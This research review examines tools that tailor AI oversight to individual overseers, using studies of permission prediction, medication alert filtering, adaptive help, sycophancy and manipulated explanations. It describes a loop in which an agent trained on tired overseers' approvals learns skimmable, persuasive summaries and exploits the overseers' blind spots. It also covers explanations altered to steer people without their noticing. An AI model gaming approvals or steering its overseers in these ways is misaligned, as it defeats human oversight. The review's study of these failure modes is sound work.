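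Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model made only the 25.9% of decisions in which it was highly confident and left the rest to the user. Without the user's past decisions, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always allowing. Adding decisions from just one to four earlier tasks raised it to 77.7%.

These figures exclude the cases in which users wanted to be asked again, which made up more than half of their answers. On average, participants chose "always" for about 34% of requests and "never" for about 11%. The test therefore covered only the choices people were willing to make permanent, and many of the excluded answers may have depended on the circumstances.

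Accuracy also varied widely between people, averaging 97.6% for the fifth of users whom the model predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. Users in the second group had shorter records on average, and more of them would share data in some areas of life but not others. One user generally shared data about travel, health and the home but refused requests involving finance, shopping and social life. The model predicted only 49% of that person's decisions correctly. This is discouraging for tailored oversight, because an overseer with blind spots is similarly uneven, catching problems in some areas and missing them in others.

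The larger difficulty is that a correct prediction can reproduce a bad decision, because the model counts as accurate whenever it matches the participant's choice. The researchers included some requests for data that the task did not need. Participants shared such data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they recognized that it was not. Only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary.

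That may be acceptable for personal data, since people are entitled to share more than a service needs. But an overseer's approval of a dangerous command can be wrong regardless of the overseer's preferences, and other people may suffer the consequences.

### Choosing the form of help

Other systems use a person's record to choose what kind of help to give. For instance, someone who often accepts bad advice might have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, while someone who rarely does might see the AI's answer immediately.

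This approach makes sense only if over-reliance is a reasonably stable trait. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) provides some evidence that it is. All participants were equally expert, and each person's rate of over-reliance remained stable throughout the study. Personality questionnaires barely predicted this rate, so a tool would have to learn it from behavior. The study does not show that the rate would be the same months later or on different work.

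In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to adapt assistance to each person's overreliance rate. Their exploratory analysis suggests that people use a given form of help differently depending on what help they received before. The tool's earlier choices would therefore affect the behavior it is meant to learn.

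Several related systems use different training targets:

- *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) predicts whether a person will rely on the AI with and without a cue about its reliability. The system can then save the cue for moments when it should make a difference.
- Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, learn a separate policy for each person by trying different kinds of support and favoring those that work. Their simulations examine which patterns of expertise make a personal policy better than a common one, since tailoring need not benefit everyone.
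- *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns from stored records of past decisions and can aim either for accurate decisions or for the person's own learning.
- Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and Fernández-Diego (2025), in *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces*, train a separate program for each user, partly on which versions of an interface that user prefers.

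The last system is the most personalized, but its measures of success are satisfaction and engagement. An overseer might prefer a screen with fewer warnings and miss more problems because of it.

A single rate of over-reliance can hide a blind spot, and so can an overall hit rate. To detect the blind spot, a policy would need to record the kind of problem as well as the outcome, which would require many more cases with known answers.

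### Training targets and good oversight

Each method can succeed at its own target while the overseer continues to miss serious problems:

| Method | What the training aims for | What good oversight also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Drone highlighting | A simulated user whose beliefs match the readings, with few highlights | A real person who understands what the readings mean and acts in time |
| Gaze-based reliance estimates | Telling proper checking from too little or too much | Checks that lead to the right judgment |
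| Permission prediction | Matching the user's own "always" and "never" choices | Refusing dangerous actions, including kinds the user habitually allows |
| Choosing the form of help | Accurate decisions, suitable reliance or learning, depending on the system | A high hit rate for each serious kind of problem, with few false alarms |
| Preference-trained interfaces | A display that the user likes | Warnings that the user needs but may find unwelcome |

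## When does tailoring accommodate a blind spot instead of correcting it?

A tailored tool may accommodate a blind spot because it calculates that the drawbacks of helping the overseer outweigh the benefits, or because it copies the overseer's past decisions, including the mistakes. The overseer's approvals may also become training data for the AI system they oversee, which then learns to produce whatever the overseer will approve.

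### When help doesn't seem worth the cost

Because highlights cost attention, a tool may show one only when the expected benefit exceeds that cost. Let q0 be the chance that the overseer notices a problem without a highlight, and q1 the chance with one. Let L be the loss if the overseer misses the problem, and c the cost of the highlight. Highlighting pays if:

**(q1 − q0) × L > c**

The table applies this rule to three imaginary overseers, with a loss of 10 for a missed problem and 1 for a highlight.

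| Overseer | Chance of noticing without a highlight | Chance with a highlight | Benefit of the highlight | Does the tool show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 3.0 | Yes |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | No |
| E | 0.05 | 0.80 | 7.5 | Yes |

D and E have the same blind spot. The tool corrects E's because E responds to the highlight, and accommodates D's because D mostly doesn't. D needs help much more than C does, but the rule depends on how much a highlight would improve each person's performance, not on how much each one misses. Raising the loss for a missed problem to 25 would make a highlight for D worth 1.25, so the tool would show it, but D would still miss 90% of these problems.

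Suppose the tool can also call in a colleague who catches 80% of whatever the overseer misses, at a cost of 2. D misses 95% of these problems without a highlight, so the colleague is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10, or 7.6. D still has the weakness, but far fewer problems get through. The colleague isn't worth calling for C or E, who miss only 10% and 20% once they have the highlight. Under the same rule, D got no help when highlights were the only option but now gets the colleague, the most expensive help available.

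These calculations assume that there is definitely a problem. If a problem is only possible, the tool must multiply the benefit by its probability. At 25%, even the colleague is worth only 1.9 for D, just under the cost. Most suspicious actions in ordinary work are harmless, so a tool that sets the loss too low will seldom offer help to anyone.

Klößner and colleagues note a similar effect in their drone dashboard, where training discourages highlights that the simulated user will probably not look at. They also warn of the opposite error, showing so many highlights that they distract the user. A version of the dashboard that predicted an individual's gaze could learn to withhold rotor warnings from someone who tends to ignore them.

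A low q1 may also be due more to the highlight than to the person. D might ignore a red border around a command because D doesn't know why the command is dangerous, but respond well to a one-line explanation. If the tool has tried only the border, it will wrongly classify D as someone who can't be helped.

The tool must estimate these chances from observations, and it may stop showing useful highlights too early. Suppose highlights raise an overseer's chance of noticing a certain type of problem from 0.05 to 0.30. Their benefit is then 2.5, which easily outweighs their downside. But the overseer still has about a one-in-six chance of missing five highlighted problems in a row. If the tool then stops showing the highlights, it will never collect the observations needed to correct its estimate.

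### When the tool learns from the overseer's own decisions

A tool that learns from approvals and rejections can lose the evidence of its mistakes in the same way. Suppose that overseers F and G each see 100 actions of one kind, 10 of them harmful (these numbers are also invented). F rejects 8 of the harmful actions and G rejects 1, and neither rejects any harmless ones. The tool stops asking an overseer about any kind of action that they reject less than 2% of the time. F rejects 8% of these actions, so the tool keeps asking F about them. G rejects only 1%, so the tool stops asking G, who then catches none of the harmful actions instead of one in ten.

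The immediate loss is small because G was catching so little, but the harm lasts because the tool no longer gathers any data that could reveal the mistake. G can't reject an action that never appears on the screen, so the log will contain no further objections, however many harmful actions go through and even if G later learns to recognize them.

Someone with a 30% chance of catching each harmful action will, through bad luck, catch at most one of the ten about 15% of the time, and the tool would then stop asking that person too. A tool that asks less often instead of stopping, as the coding agent Hedwig does, loses the evidence more slowly.

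Overseers can also learn about the AI system from permission prompts. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a quarter of the prompts included data that the task didn't need. On those prompts, 78.8% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68.0% on the more numerous prompts that asked only for necessary data. The researchers concluded that the agent's mistakes led people to reconsider what they would permit. Overseers who no longer see the prompts can't reconsider their permissions in this way.

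Data from other people won't necessarily correct for G's blind spot. The permission model in that study uses data from users who have made similar decisions, so a version for overseers might predict G's decisions from those of others with the same blind spot. Some mistakes are also very common. Participants shared the name of their online workspace in 88.9% of the cases where the task didn't require it, so even a model that averaged everyone's answers would learn to share it.

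### What medication alerts show

Medication warnings in hospitals are a close parallel to approval prompts. Prescribing software warns about drug interactions, allergies and wrong doses, but clinicians override as many as 96% of the warnings, according to *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). An obvious remedy is to predict which warnings a physician will reject and hide them.

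In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which alerts individual physicians would reject. They used 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. Their model took account of the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the physician's identity. They proposed that if the model predicted a physician would reject an alert, the software should hide it or show a milder version that didn't interrupt. A weekly email would list all the alerts, including the hidden ones.

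The best model correctly identified 87% of the alerts that physicians accepted, so it would have hidden or softened the other 13% or so. The email would let physicians notice what they had missed, but possibly several days after they had prescribed the drug.

Like the permission model, such a filter can be accurate and still copy bad decisions. In one study that Graafsma and colleagues reviewed, Liu and others used almost 3.5 million alerts to develop and test a similar filter. Their best model could remove 54% of alerts while keeping at least 99% of those that users heeded. Because the 99% is based only on users' responses, the filter counts as accurate even when it removes a correct alert that users ignored.

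Such alerts may be common. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied warnings about drug interactions in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. It examined eight overrides by each of the 62 providers who overrode the most alerts, and found that 158 of these 496 overrides, almost a third, were not appropriate. Some of the 158 exposed patients to a risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. A filter that learned from these providers' decisions would treat all 496 alerts as useless.

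It isn't known how often these filters harm patients. Only two of the ten systems that Graafsma and colleagues reviewed were in use in hospitals, and neither predicted users' responses. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, report that suppressing alerts according to each prescriber's habits is feasible at a single hospital. They found no randomized trial across several hospitals that measured whether this reduces harm from drugs.

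The same method carries less risk when it hides suggestions instead of warnings, because a programmer who doesn't see a good suggestion loses a little time, while an overseer who doesn't see a good warning may let a harmful action through. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) describes a system that predicts whether a programmer will accept a piece of suggested code and hides it if rejection is likely. Tests on past data from 535 programmers indicated that the system could hide many suggestions they would have rejected. But the researchers also found that using acceptance as the measure of success could lead to lower-quality suggestions.

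### When approvals train the supervised AI

Approvals can also affect the AI system that the overseer is supposed to check. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could create a feedback loop:

1. An overseer becomes tired or loses track of what an agent is doing.
2. The overseer approves plans more quickly and accepts explanations because they read well.
3. The developer treats these approvals as evidence of success when training the agent.
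4. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.
5. The new summaries encourage even less checking, and the next round of approvals is less reliable still.

Tailoring can accommodate a blind spot without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval but want correct, properly checked actions. The problem could also spread beyond the overseers who gave the approvals, since developers often train one model for many users. An AI system that could predict which problems an overseer tends to miss might also come to exploit that knowledge.

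Mitchell and colleagues suggest the loop is possible but have not measured it. The best available test of one of its assumptions, that people generally reward agreement, is in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines three sets of human judgments of the kind developers use to train chat models, in which people choose between alternative responses. If the assumption is right, the chosen responses should agree with the user more than the rejected ones.

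The researchers found only a weak preference for agreeable responses. In one dataset, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two datasets were 8.6 and 1.5 points. People often favored agreement most where the user was right, which is harmless. On false claims about moral or personal matters, people favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in one dataset but slightly favored the less agreeable one in another.

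So human feedback doesn't always teach models to flatter people. But the results don't rule out the loop, because these people were comparing chat responses, not approving a long series of agent actions. Approvals from a tired overseer could be considerably worse training data.

The same paper provides some evidence that training can amplify a bias in whoever grades the responses. The researchers selected 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement. For each value, they trained one version of a small language model with an AI judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. To reward social harmony, for example, they instructed the judge to favor responses that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

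After 10 training steps, the two groups of models differed by only 0.34 percentage points in how often they agreed inappropriately. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points (39.88% against 36.93%). The effect was consistent but small, and the researchers had chosen the values to elicit it. Values picked at random pushed the models in both directions.

### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

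A model can also adapt to a user without further training if it receives a profile of that person or a memory of past conversations. This matters for oversight because a language model may explain an agent's actions to the overseer or advise on whether to approve them. Several recent experiments measure whether personalization increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't, but none involves people overseeing AI agents.

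Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to elicit agreement with a doubtful claim. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the extra text alone can't explain the result. The profile's effect fell to 3.87 points when a long technical conversation separated it from the message.

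Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from those who seemed most open to it. If advice on approvals follows the same pattern, the models will be least likely to correct the overseers who most resist correction.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts, all based on online posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 45 percentage points more likely to give advice without finding fault with the user. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but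 GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

For the three models that changed, the full conversations had much smaller effects, between 2 and 12 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the response, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profiles. If so, a designer could reduce the risk by changing the instruction while still giving the model the same facts about an overseer.

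Memory systems can also separate a mistaken belief from its correction. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. They then asked models related questions, giving them either the whole conversation or only what a commercial memory system had stored from it, and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one.

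On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation, and 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of the time with the three memory systems. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the way memory systems compress conversations. A system may store the user's claim but discard the assistant's objection to it.

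Something similar could happen to overseer A. Suppose A remarks that it is normal for a deployment script to read passwords, and the assistant replies that this is true of only one script. If the system stores only A's remark, the assistant may later describe a dangerous attempt to read passwords as routine. It would then reassure A about the kind of action that A already tends to miss.

Other results are more encouraging. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with randomly generated descriptions of a user's background and personality. The models generally became more emotionally supportive, but the effect on their independence depended on their role. They challenged the user's view of the problem more often when giving personal advice, but became more open to the user's position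 in debates, where they acted more like peers. Personalization did not systematically increase agreement with mistakes on factual questions.

The studies may disagree partly because they gave the models different information about the user. Kelley and Riedl's descriptions contained random traits, whereas the memories in Bensal and colleagues' experiment contained the mistaken belief itself. A log of an overseer's past approvals is more like the second case, since it may include the mistakes that the tool should help correct. The results for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus show that a model can receive a user's profile without becoming much more agreeable, at least on these tests.

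### The case for tailoring

A fixed interface can accommodate blind spots too, since it will go on giving overseer A the same inadequate help with passwords and keys.

A tool can also create new weaknesses by showing too many useless warnings. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 7.3% of the alerts from one medication system were clinically appropriate, and suggests that the useless alerts led physicians to override the others out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the same danger, in which clinicians override alerts automatically and overlook those that could prevent harm. A tool that kept every alert to avoid accommodating anyone's blind spots could therefore make everyone worse at noticing the important ones.

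Overseers' past decisions also contain useful information. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that people may override an alert because it duplicates another, they know of an exception, or they have made a sound clinical judgment. Even among the 62 providers who overrode the most alerts, about two-thirds of the overrides were appropriate. A tool that treated every approval or override as a sign of carelessness would waste people's time and probably lose their trust.

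The strongest argument for tailoring is that a tool can't direct help to a weakness it hasn't detected. Overseer E went from noticing 5% of certain problems to noticing 80% because the tool had identified that a highlight would work. Showing everyone the same highlight would also have helped E, but it would have distracted people who didn't need it. If the tool highlighted dozens of kinds of problem for everyone, the highlights would no longer direct each person's attention to the problems they tend to miss.

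Memory can also help the overseer. When users in Bensal and colleagues' conversations held correct beliefs, the memory systems led models to replace wrong answers with right ones in 72% to 87% of cases on moral questions and about 40% on science. One memory system led models to adopt users' mistakes on 42.1% of moral questions when users stood by them despite criticism, but on only 6.9% when users admitted them. Memory seems to strengthen the influence of whatever it contains, whether that is a misconception or its correction.

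### When each side is right

Approvals alone can't show whether overseer A is expressing a preference or missing something, so the tool needs other evidence of which actions were harmful, such as planted errors or a later investigation.

Tailoring is therefore most likely to correct a blind spot when the tool can compare the overseer's decisions with known answers. It also requires either a kind of help that works for this overseer or someone else who can check what they miss. Overseer D benefits only if someone else can check. The tool must also keep collecting evidence after it changes the interface, or an early mistake could become permanent.

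If approvals are the only evidence the designer has, giving every overseer the same interface is usually safer for actions that could cause serious harm, provided its warnings are accurate enough for people to keep reading them. If most of the warnings are useless, the designer can use evidence about the warnings themselves to remove the worst ones for everyone. For instance, a record that a patient has already tolerated a drug is a good reason to suppress an allergy alert for it, whoever is prescribing.

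Accommodating a blind spot can occasionally be reasonable. Overseer G answered 100 prompts to catch one harmful action. If dropping those prompts left G enough attention to catch two equally harmful actions elsewhere, total harm would fall, even though all ten harmful actions of the first kind would now get through. That trade might be acceptable if the damage were minor and easy to reverse. If one of those actions could destroy a company's data, someone else would have to check them before the tool stopped asking G.

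Approvals are also a reasonable guide when the decision is the overseer's to make, such as whether an agent may reformat a programmer's files. A tool may therefore need to learn from approvals for some actions and disregard them for others, even when the overseer has been consistent.

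## What happens when people work with tailored support?

Tailoring can be as simple as giving each person their own threshold for help, which Calhoun and colleagues tested in *Tailored Performance-Based Adaptive Levels of Automation* (2012). In *Performance-Based Adaptive Automation* (2021), Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues studied how many kinds of task, and which measures of response time, should trigger a change in the level of automation.

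A personal threshold usually changes only when help arrives, but newer experiments with AI advice also vary the form of help. People often made better decisions with tailored help than with a standard form of AI advice. It is less clear that they did better than with the best single form of help for everyone. That comparison matters because one tool for everyone is simpler to build and test, and doesn't need a record of each person's mistakes.

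### Hiding wrong advice from people who would follow it

Swaroop and colleagues came closest to testing whether software can correct a known individual weakness, in this case over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice. In their main experiment, 526 people recruited online played doctors treating aliens during a 20-minute shift, with a countdown on the screen. Each patient was a logic puzzle with a best medicine, sometimes an acceptable but inferior one, and several wrong ones. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

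The software first planted two wrong recommendations in easy puzzles and used people's answers to classify them as over-reliers or not, which took about six minutes on average. In an earlier experiment with 147 people, two planted errors had identified over-reliers with 92% accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because Swaroop and colleagues defined an over-relier by the person's record over the first ten minutes. That record seems to have included the planted errors, so the two answers counted toward the result they were used to predict.

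After the two planted errors, the software followed one of four rules, assigned at random. The tailored rule hid the AI's wrong advice from over-reliers and showed them its correct advice before they answered. It showed everyone else both correct and wrong advice, usually before they answered. A "maladaptive" rule swapped these two treatments. The other two rules did not depend on whether someone was an over-relier. One always showed the advice before people answered, and the other chose a form of help at random.

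The table groups the results by what people saw. Each figure is the average score, in points out of 100, relative to the AI's own score of about 70.

| Treatment | Over-reliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Advice hidden when wrong, otherwise shown first | +3 (tailored) | +8 (swapped) |
| Advice shown even when wrong, usually first | −3 (swapped) | +5 (tailored) |
| Advice always shown first | −3 | +9 |
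| Random mix, including no advice | −10 | +9 |

Over-reliers scored about 6 points higher with the tailored rule than when they always saw the advice first. The difference was statistically significant, so the software did correct their weakness, in that fewer wrong recommendations led to wrong answers. Averaged over all participants, though, the tailored rule was no better than always showing the advice first. Both groups averaged 4 points above the AI.

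The table also casts doubt on the need to tailor at all. Hiding wrong advice from everyone would have done at least as well as the tailored rule, without classifying anyone. Over-reliers would still have scored 3 points above the AI, and the others would have scored about 8 points above it instead of 5. The difference between 5 and 8 could be due to chance, but these results don't show that the two groups needed different help.

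Both this rule and the tailored one require the software to identify when its advice is wrong, so that it can hide that advice. Swaroop and colleagues supplied this information by treating the AI as "uncertain" in exactly the cases where its answer was wrong. Real AI systems are sometimes wrong with high confidence, and hiding advice whenever confidence is low would also remove some good advice.

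Hiding advice also works only if people can do the task without the AI, as these participants could with the puzzles. The overseer of a coding agent can't review a command without seeing it, but a tool could hide the agent's argument for the command until the overseer has judged the command independently.

### What happened to the careful people

People who were not over-reliers accepted wrong advice 41% of the time in the second half of the shift when they had their tailored rule. People of the same type who got a random mix of help accepted it 18% of the time. Swaroop and colleagues think the random mix taught people to check the AI's suggestions. With the tailored rule, some learned to check them, some ignored the AI and others simply followed it.

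This was an exploratory analysis, and the form of help may explain part of the difference. The random mix sometimes required people to answer before they saw the advice, which makes the advice easier to resist. But the result suggests that a classification can become outdated because of what the software does with it. If a tool identifies an overseer as careful and relaxes its precautions, the overseer may become less careful.

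People who were not over-reliers rated the swapped rule as clearly the most helpful, at 0.73 on a scale apparently centered on zero, compared with −0.03 for the rule meant for them. They were also faster with it, taking 39.8 seconds per puzzle instead of 50.6, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two rules. Choosing a rule by ratings would have worked well for these people, but mainly because the swapped rule saved time.

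Over-reliance in this experiment was also a general tendency, not a blind spot. The software did not look for people who missed only one kind of error. Over-reliers reported putting less effort into the task, so many might have spotted the wrong answers if they had tried harder. But Overseer A, who misses attempts to read passwords and keys, might be working as hard as anyone.

### Responding to changes in trust

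People's willingness to accept advice also varies from moment to moment. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 decisions. Some were members of the public answering science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing invented patients. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

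The researchers then used these ratings to choose what to show. The AI gave reasons for its answer if trust was below 5, and reasons why that answer might be wrong if trust was above 8. Each version of the experiment had either 30 members of the public or 20 doctors. Both kinds of explanation reduced the errors they targeted.

In a later test, 60 people answered science questions with help from a real language model. The table covers only cases when trust was very low or very high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

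| Measure | No adaptation | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The experiments also suggest that adapting explanations works better than always showing the same kind. Doctors who always saw supporting reasons made less accurate diagnoses than those who never did. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust who always saw reasons against its answers did worse than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop examining explanations that appear every time.

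However, no group saw the same number of explanations at moments unrelated to trust, so occasional explanations may work well whenever they appear. The delay may also matter, since people who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. A separate test found that a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. A pause is much easier to build than an explanation and cannot contain false information.

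The explanations could also affect how often people reached very low or very high trust, so comparisons limited to those moments may have drawn on different kinds of people in each group, even though the researchers assigned people at random. Srinivasan and Thomason largely avoided this problem by also comparing all the decisions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, whatever the level of trust. They still found improvements in almost every case, although the gains from reasons against the AI's answer were smaller.

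This method would be hard to use in real oversight. Participants learned the correct answer after every decision, which helped them update their trust, whereas an overseer may never learn whether an approval was a mistake. Few overseers would rate their trust after every action, either. The researchers tried five ways of inferring trust from the record of decisions, but none scored above 0.5 at detecting either low or high trust, on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms and equals 1 for perfect detection.

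The thresholds were the same for everyone, so this was adaptation to a momentary state, not tailoring. It could still help with a blind spot caused by excessive trust, but not if the overseer distrusted the agent and didn't know what to look for.

### Selecting the evidence a person sees

A tool can also influence a decision by choosing which facts to emphasize. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied people judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or would commit another crime within two years. An AI recommended an answer in each case, and GPT-4 wrote a short comment on how each fact about the person, such as education or age, might support or weaken that recommendation. Showing all these comments, or showing them one by one in random order, did not significantly improve decisions.

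The researchers then had software choose the comments. It first estimated the best decision by combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what a person would have decided alone. It then chose the comments most likely to lead the participant to that decision, based on a model of how people react to comments. After each comment, the participant agreed or disagreed, and the software updated its estimate of their thinking.

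The experiment included 447 people for the income task and 397 for the reoffending task, divided among six conditions. On income, people with the selected comments made significantly more accurate decisions than those who saw only the AI's recommendation. On reoffending, they did better than people who saw comments chosen in other ways, but Li and colleagues report no significant gain over the recommendation alone. Over-reliance fell significantly on both tasks. People with the selected comments did not reject correct advice significantly less often than people in the other conditions that included AI advice.

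People also saw fewer comments, about 3 per case instead of 5 on the income task. To check whether this explained the benefit, the researchers ran another experiment with 50 people per condition and matched the number of comments. The selected comments still led to more accurate decisions, so the choice of comments mattered.

But the selection was one-sided. On income cases where the software was steering people to follow the AI's recommendation, 64% of the comments it showed supported that recommendation. Where it was steering them to reject the recommendation, only 11% did. People made better decisions because the software usually steered them in the right direction, not because it gave them a balanced view of the evidence.

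An overseer is supposed to be an independent check. If a tool classifies an agent's action as safe and then shows mostly evidence of its safety, the overseer's approval adds little to the tool's classification. When the tool is wrong, this selective evidence may lead an overseer to miss a problem they would otherwise have caught.

### The same method can make decisions worse

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested what happens when the software misleads people. They used the two tasks described above and two others, detecting biased text and detecting toxic text. The AI explained each recommendation with scores showing how much each fact or word supposedly contributed. Some people saw scores from standard explanation methods, while others saw scores that software had altered to lead them to a chosen decision.

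The altered scores still had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but the software could otherwise choose them freely, starting from random numbers. As a result, they no longer described how the AI had reached its answer. All groups saw the same kind of recommendation, and only the explanations differed.

When Li and Yin tried to improve decisions, accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks, but not in the toxic text task, where people already did well. They also tried to create bias, and decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three tasks. For instance, they used the software to try to make people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, and the gap in false predictions of reoffending between the two groups grew.

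People did not notice the manipulation, whether it helped or harmed their decisions. They rated both kinds of altered explanation about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the genuine ones. Satisfaction surveys would therefore not have shown whether a tool was improving people's judgment or making it worse.

The software needed little information about any individual. It used one model of typical behavior for each task, based on data from 42 to 80 people. Software that modeled one overseer's habits might steer that person more effectively, for better or worse, but this experiment did not test that.

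A smaller study without tailoring suggests that AI support can do harm even when no one intends it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide, with AI support, whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. People often neglect how common a disease is when they make such judgments. One version of the AI was trained on data with too many dengue cases, so it shared this weakness. It made people worse at knowing when to rely on it and reinforced their neglect. A version trained on balanced data helped reduce the neglect.

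An overseer and a tool with the same blind spot could reinforce each other in a similar way. This could happen if the tool learned from that overseer's decisions, or if both learned from the same flawed examples.

### Better decisions without much learning

Even when tailored help improves people's decisions, they may not learn to make them without it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Buçinca and colleagues, examined both decisions and learning. Participants chose exercise programs for invented patients. For each decision, software selected one of four kinds of help, taking into account how certain the AI was and how much the participant generally enjoys demanding thought (their "need for cognition").

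The researchers trained one version of the software to maximize correct decisions and another to maximize what people learned. They measured learning by asking further questions after the help had ended. Their two experiments had 316 and 964 participants.

The version trained for accuracy improved decisions in both experiments, for people with either a high or a low need for cognition. The person and the AI together often did better than either would have alone, according to Harvard's engineering school, where the researchers did the work. The version trained for learning did not reliably increase learning. It beat the accuracy version only in the smaller experiment, among people with a low need for cognition.

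Buçinca and colleagues suggest that learning was harder to improve partly because none of the available kinds of help reliably taught people anything. Choosing carefully among poor teaching methods will not make software teach well. This is a problem for overseer A, who may need to learn to recognize an attempt to read a password, not just get the next decision right.

The researchers also found that people with a low need for cognition seldom asked for the AI's advice when it was given only on request. Letting people decide when to get help would therefore leave out some who might need it. It's unclear how much the personal information contributed to the gain in accuracy, because the software also responded to the AI's certainty about each case.

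### Advice that fits the listener

An AI adviser can tailor its arguments as well as its choice of help. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested this with 240 people who ranked three anonymized drug company stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. They chose stocks for which several rankings were defensible, so they could measure influence but not whether decisions improved.

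The study tested two kinds of personalization, separately and together. Style-based personalization matched the AI's way of speaking to the person's personality. Context-based personalization adjusted the framing and emphasis of the AI's arguments to the person's background and values. The recommendation and the evidence for it stayed the same.

Matching the arguments to the person raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of moving further toward the AI's recommendation (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38 times). Matching the style did not reliably change rankings. Neither kind of personalization detectably changed ratings of the AI's correctness, intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness or other qualities.

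People noticed the personalization and felt more influenced when the arguments matched their circumstances, but they were influenced anyway. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more toward it, even though they considered its advice less correct. This may be partly because they had further to move. In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment expertise appeared more susceptible.

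These results don't show how an overseer would respond to an agent that argues for a dangerous command. The right answer is much clearer for an unsafe command than for a stock ranking, and an experienced programmer may resist a bad argument. But the results do suggest that tailoring could weaken oversight without making the agent seem more trustworthy. An agent that explained its request in terms of the overseer's own projects and priorities might get more approvals, including for actions the overseer should reject.

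### Help at the moment of difficulty

The largest improvement in accuracy came from a small experiment on timing. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people general knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works. Software monitored the electrical activity of their skin and their mouse movements, and used a model fitted to each person to predict when they needed help. A language model then offered clarifications and explanations.

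Each person also tried a version that offered help at random moments and one that responded to the signals in reverse. Well-timed help raised accuracy from 41% to 62%. That is a relative increase of about half; the "21% improvement" in the abstract is in percentage points. The software missed 22.9% of the occasions when people needed help, compared with 50.9% without the right timing. People also accepted the well-timed help more often and rated the system as more efficient, dependable and benevolent.

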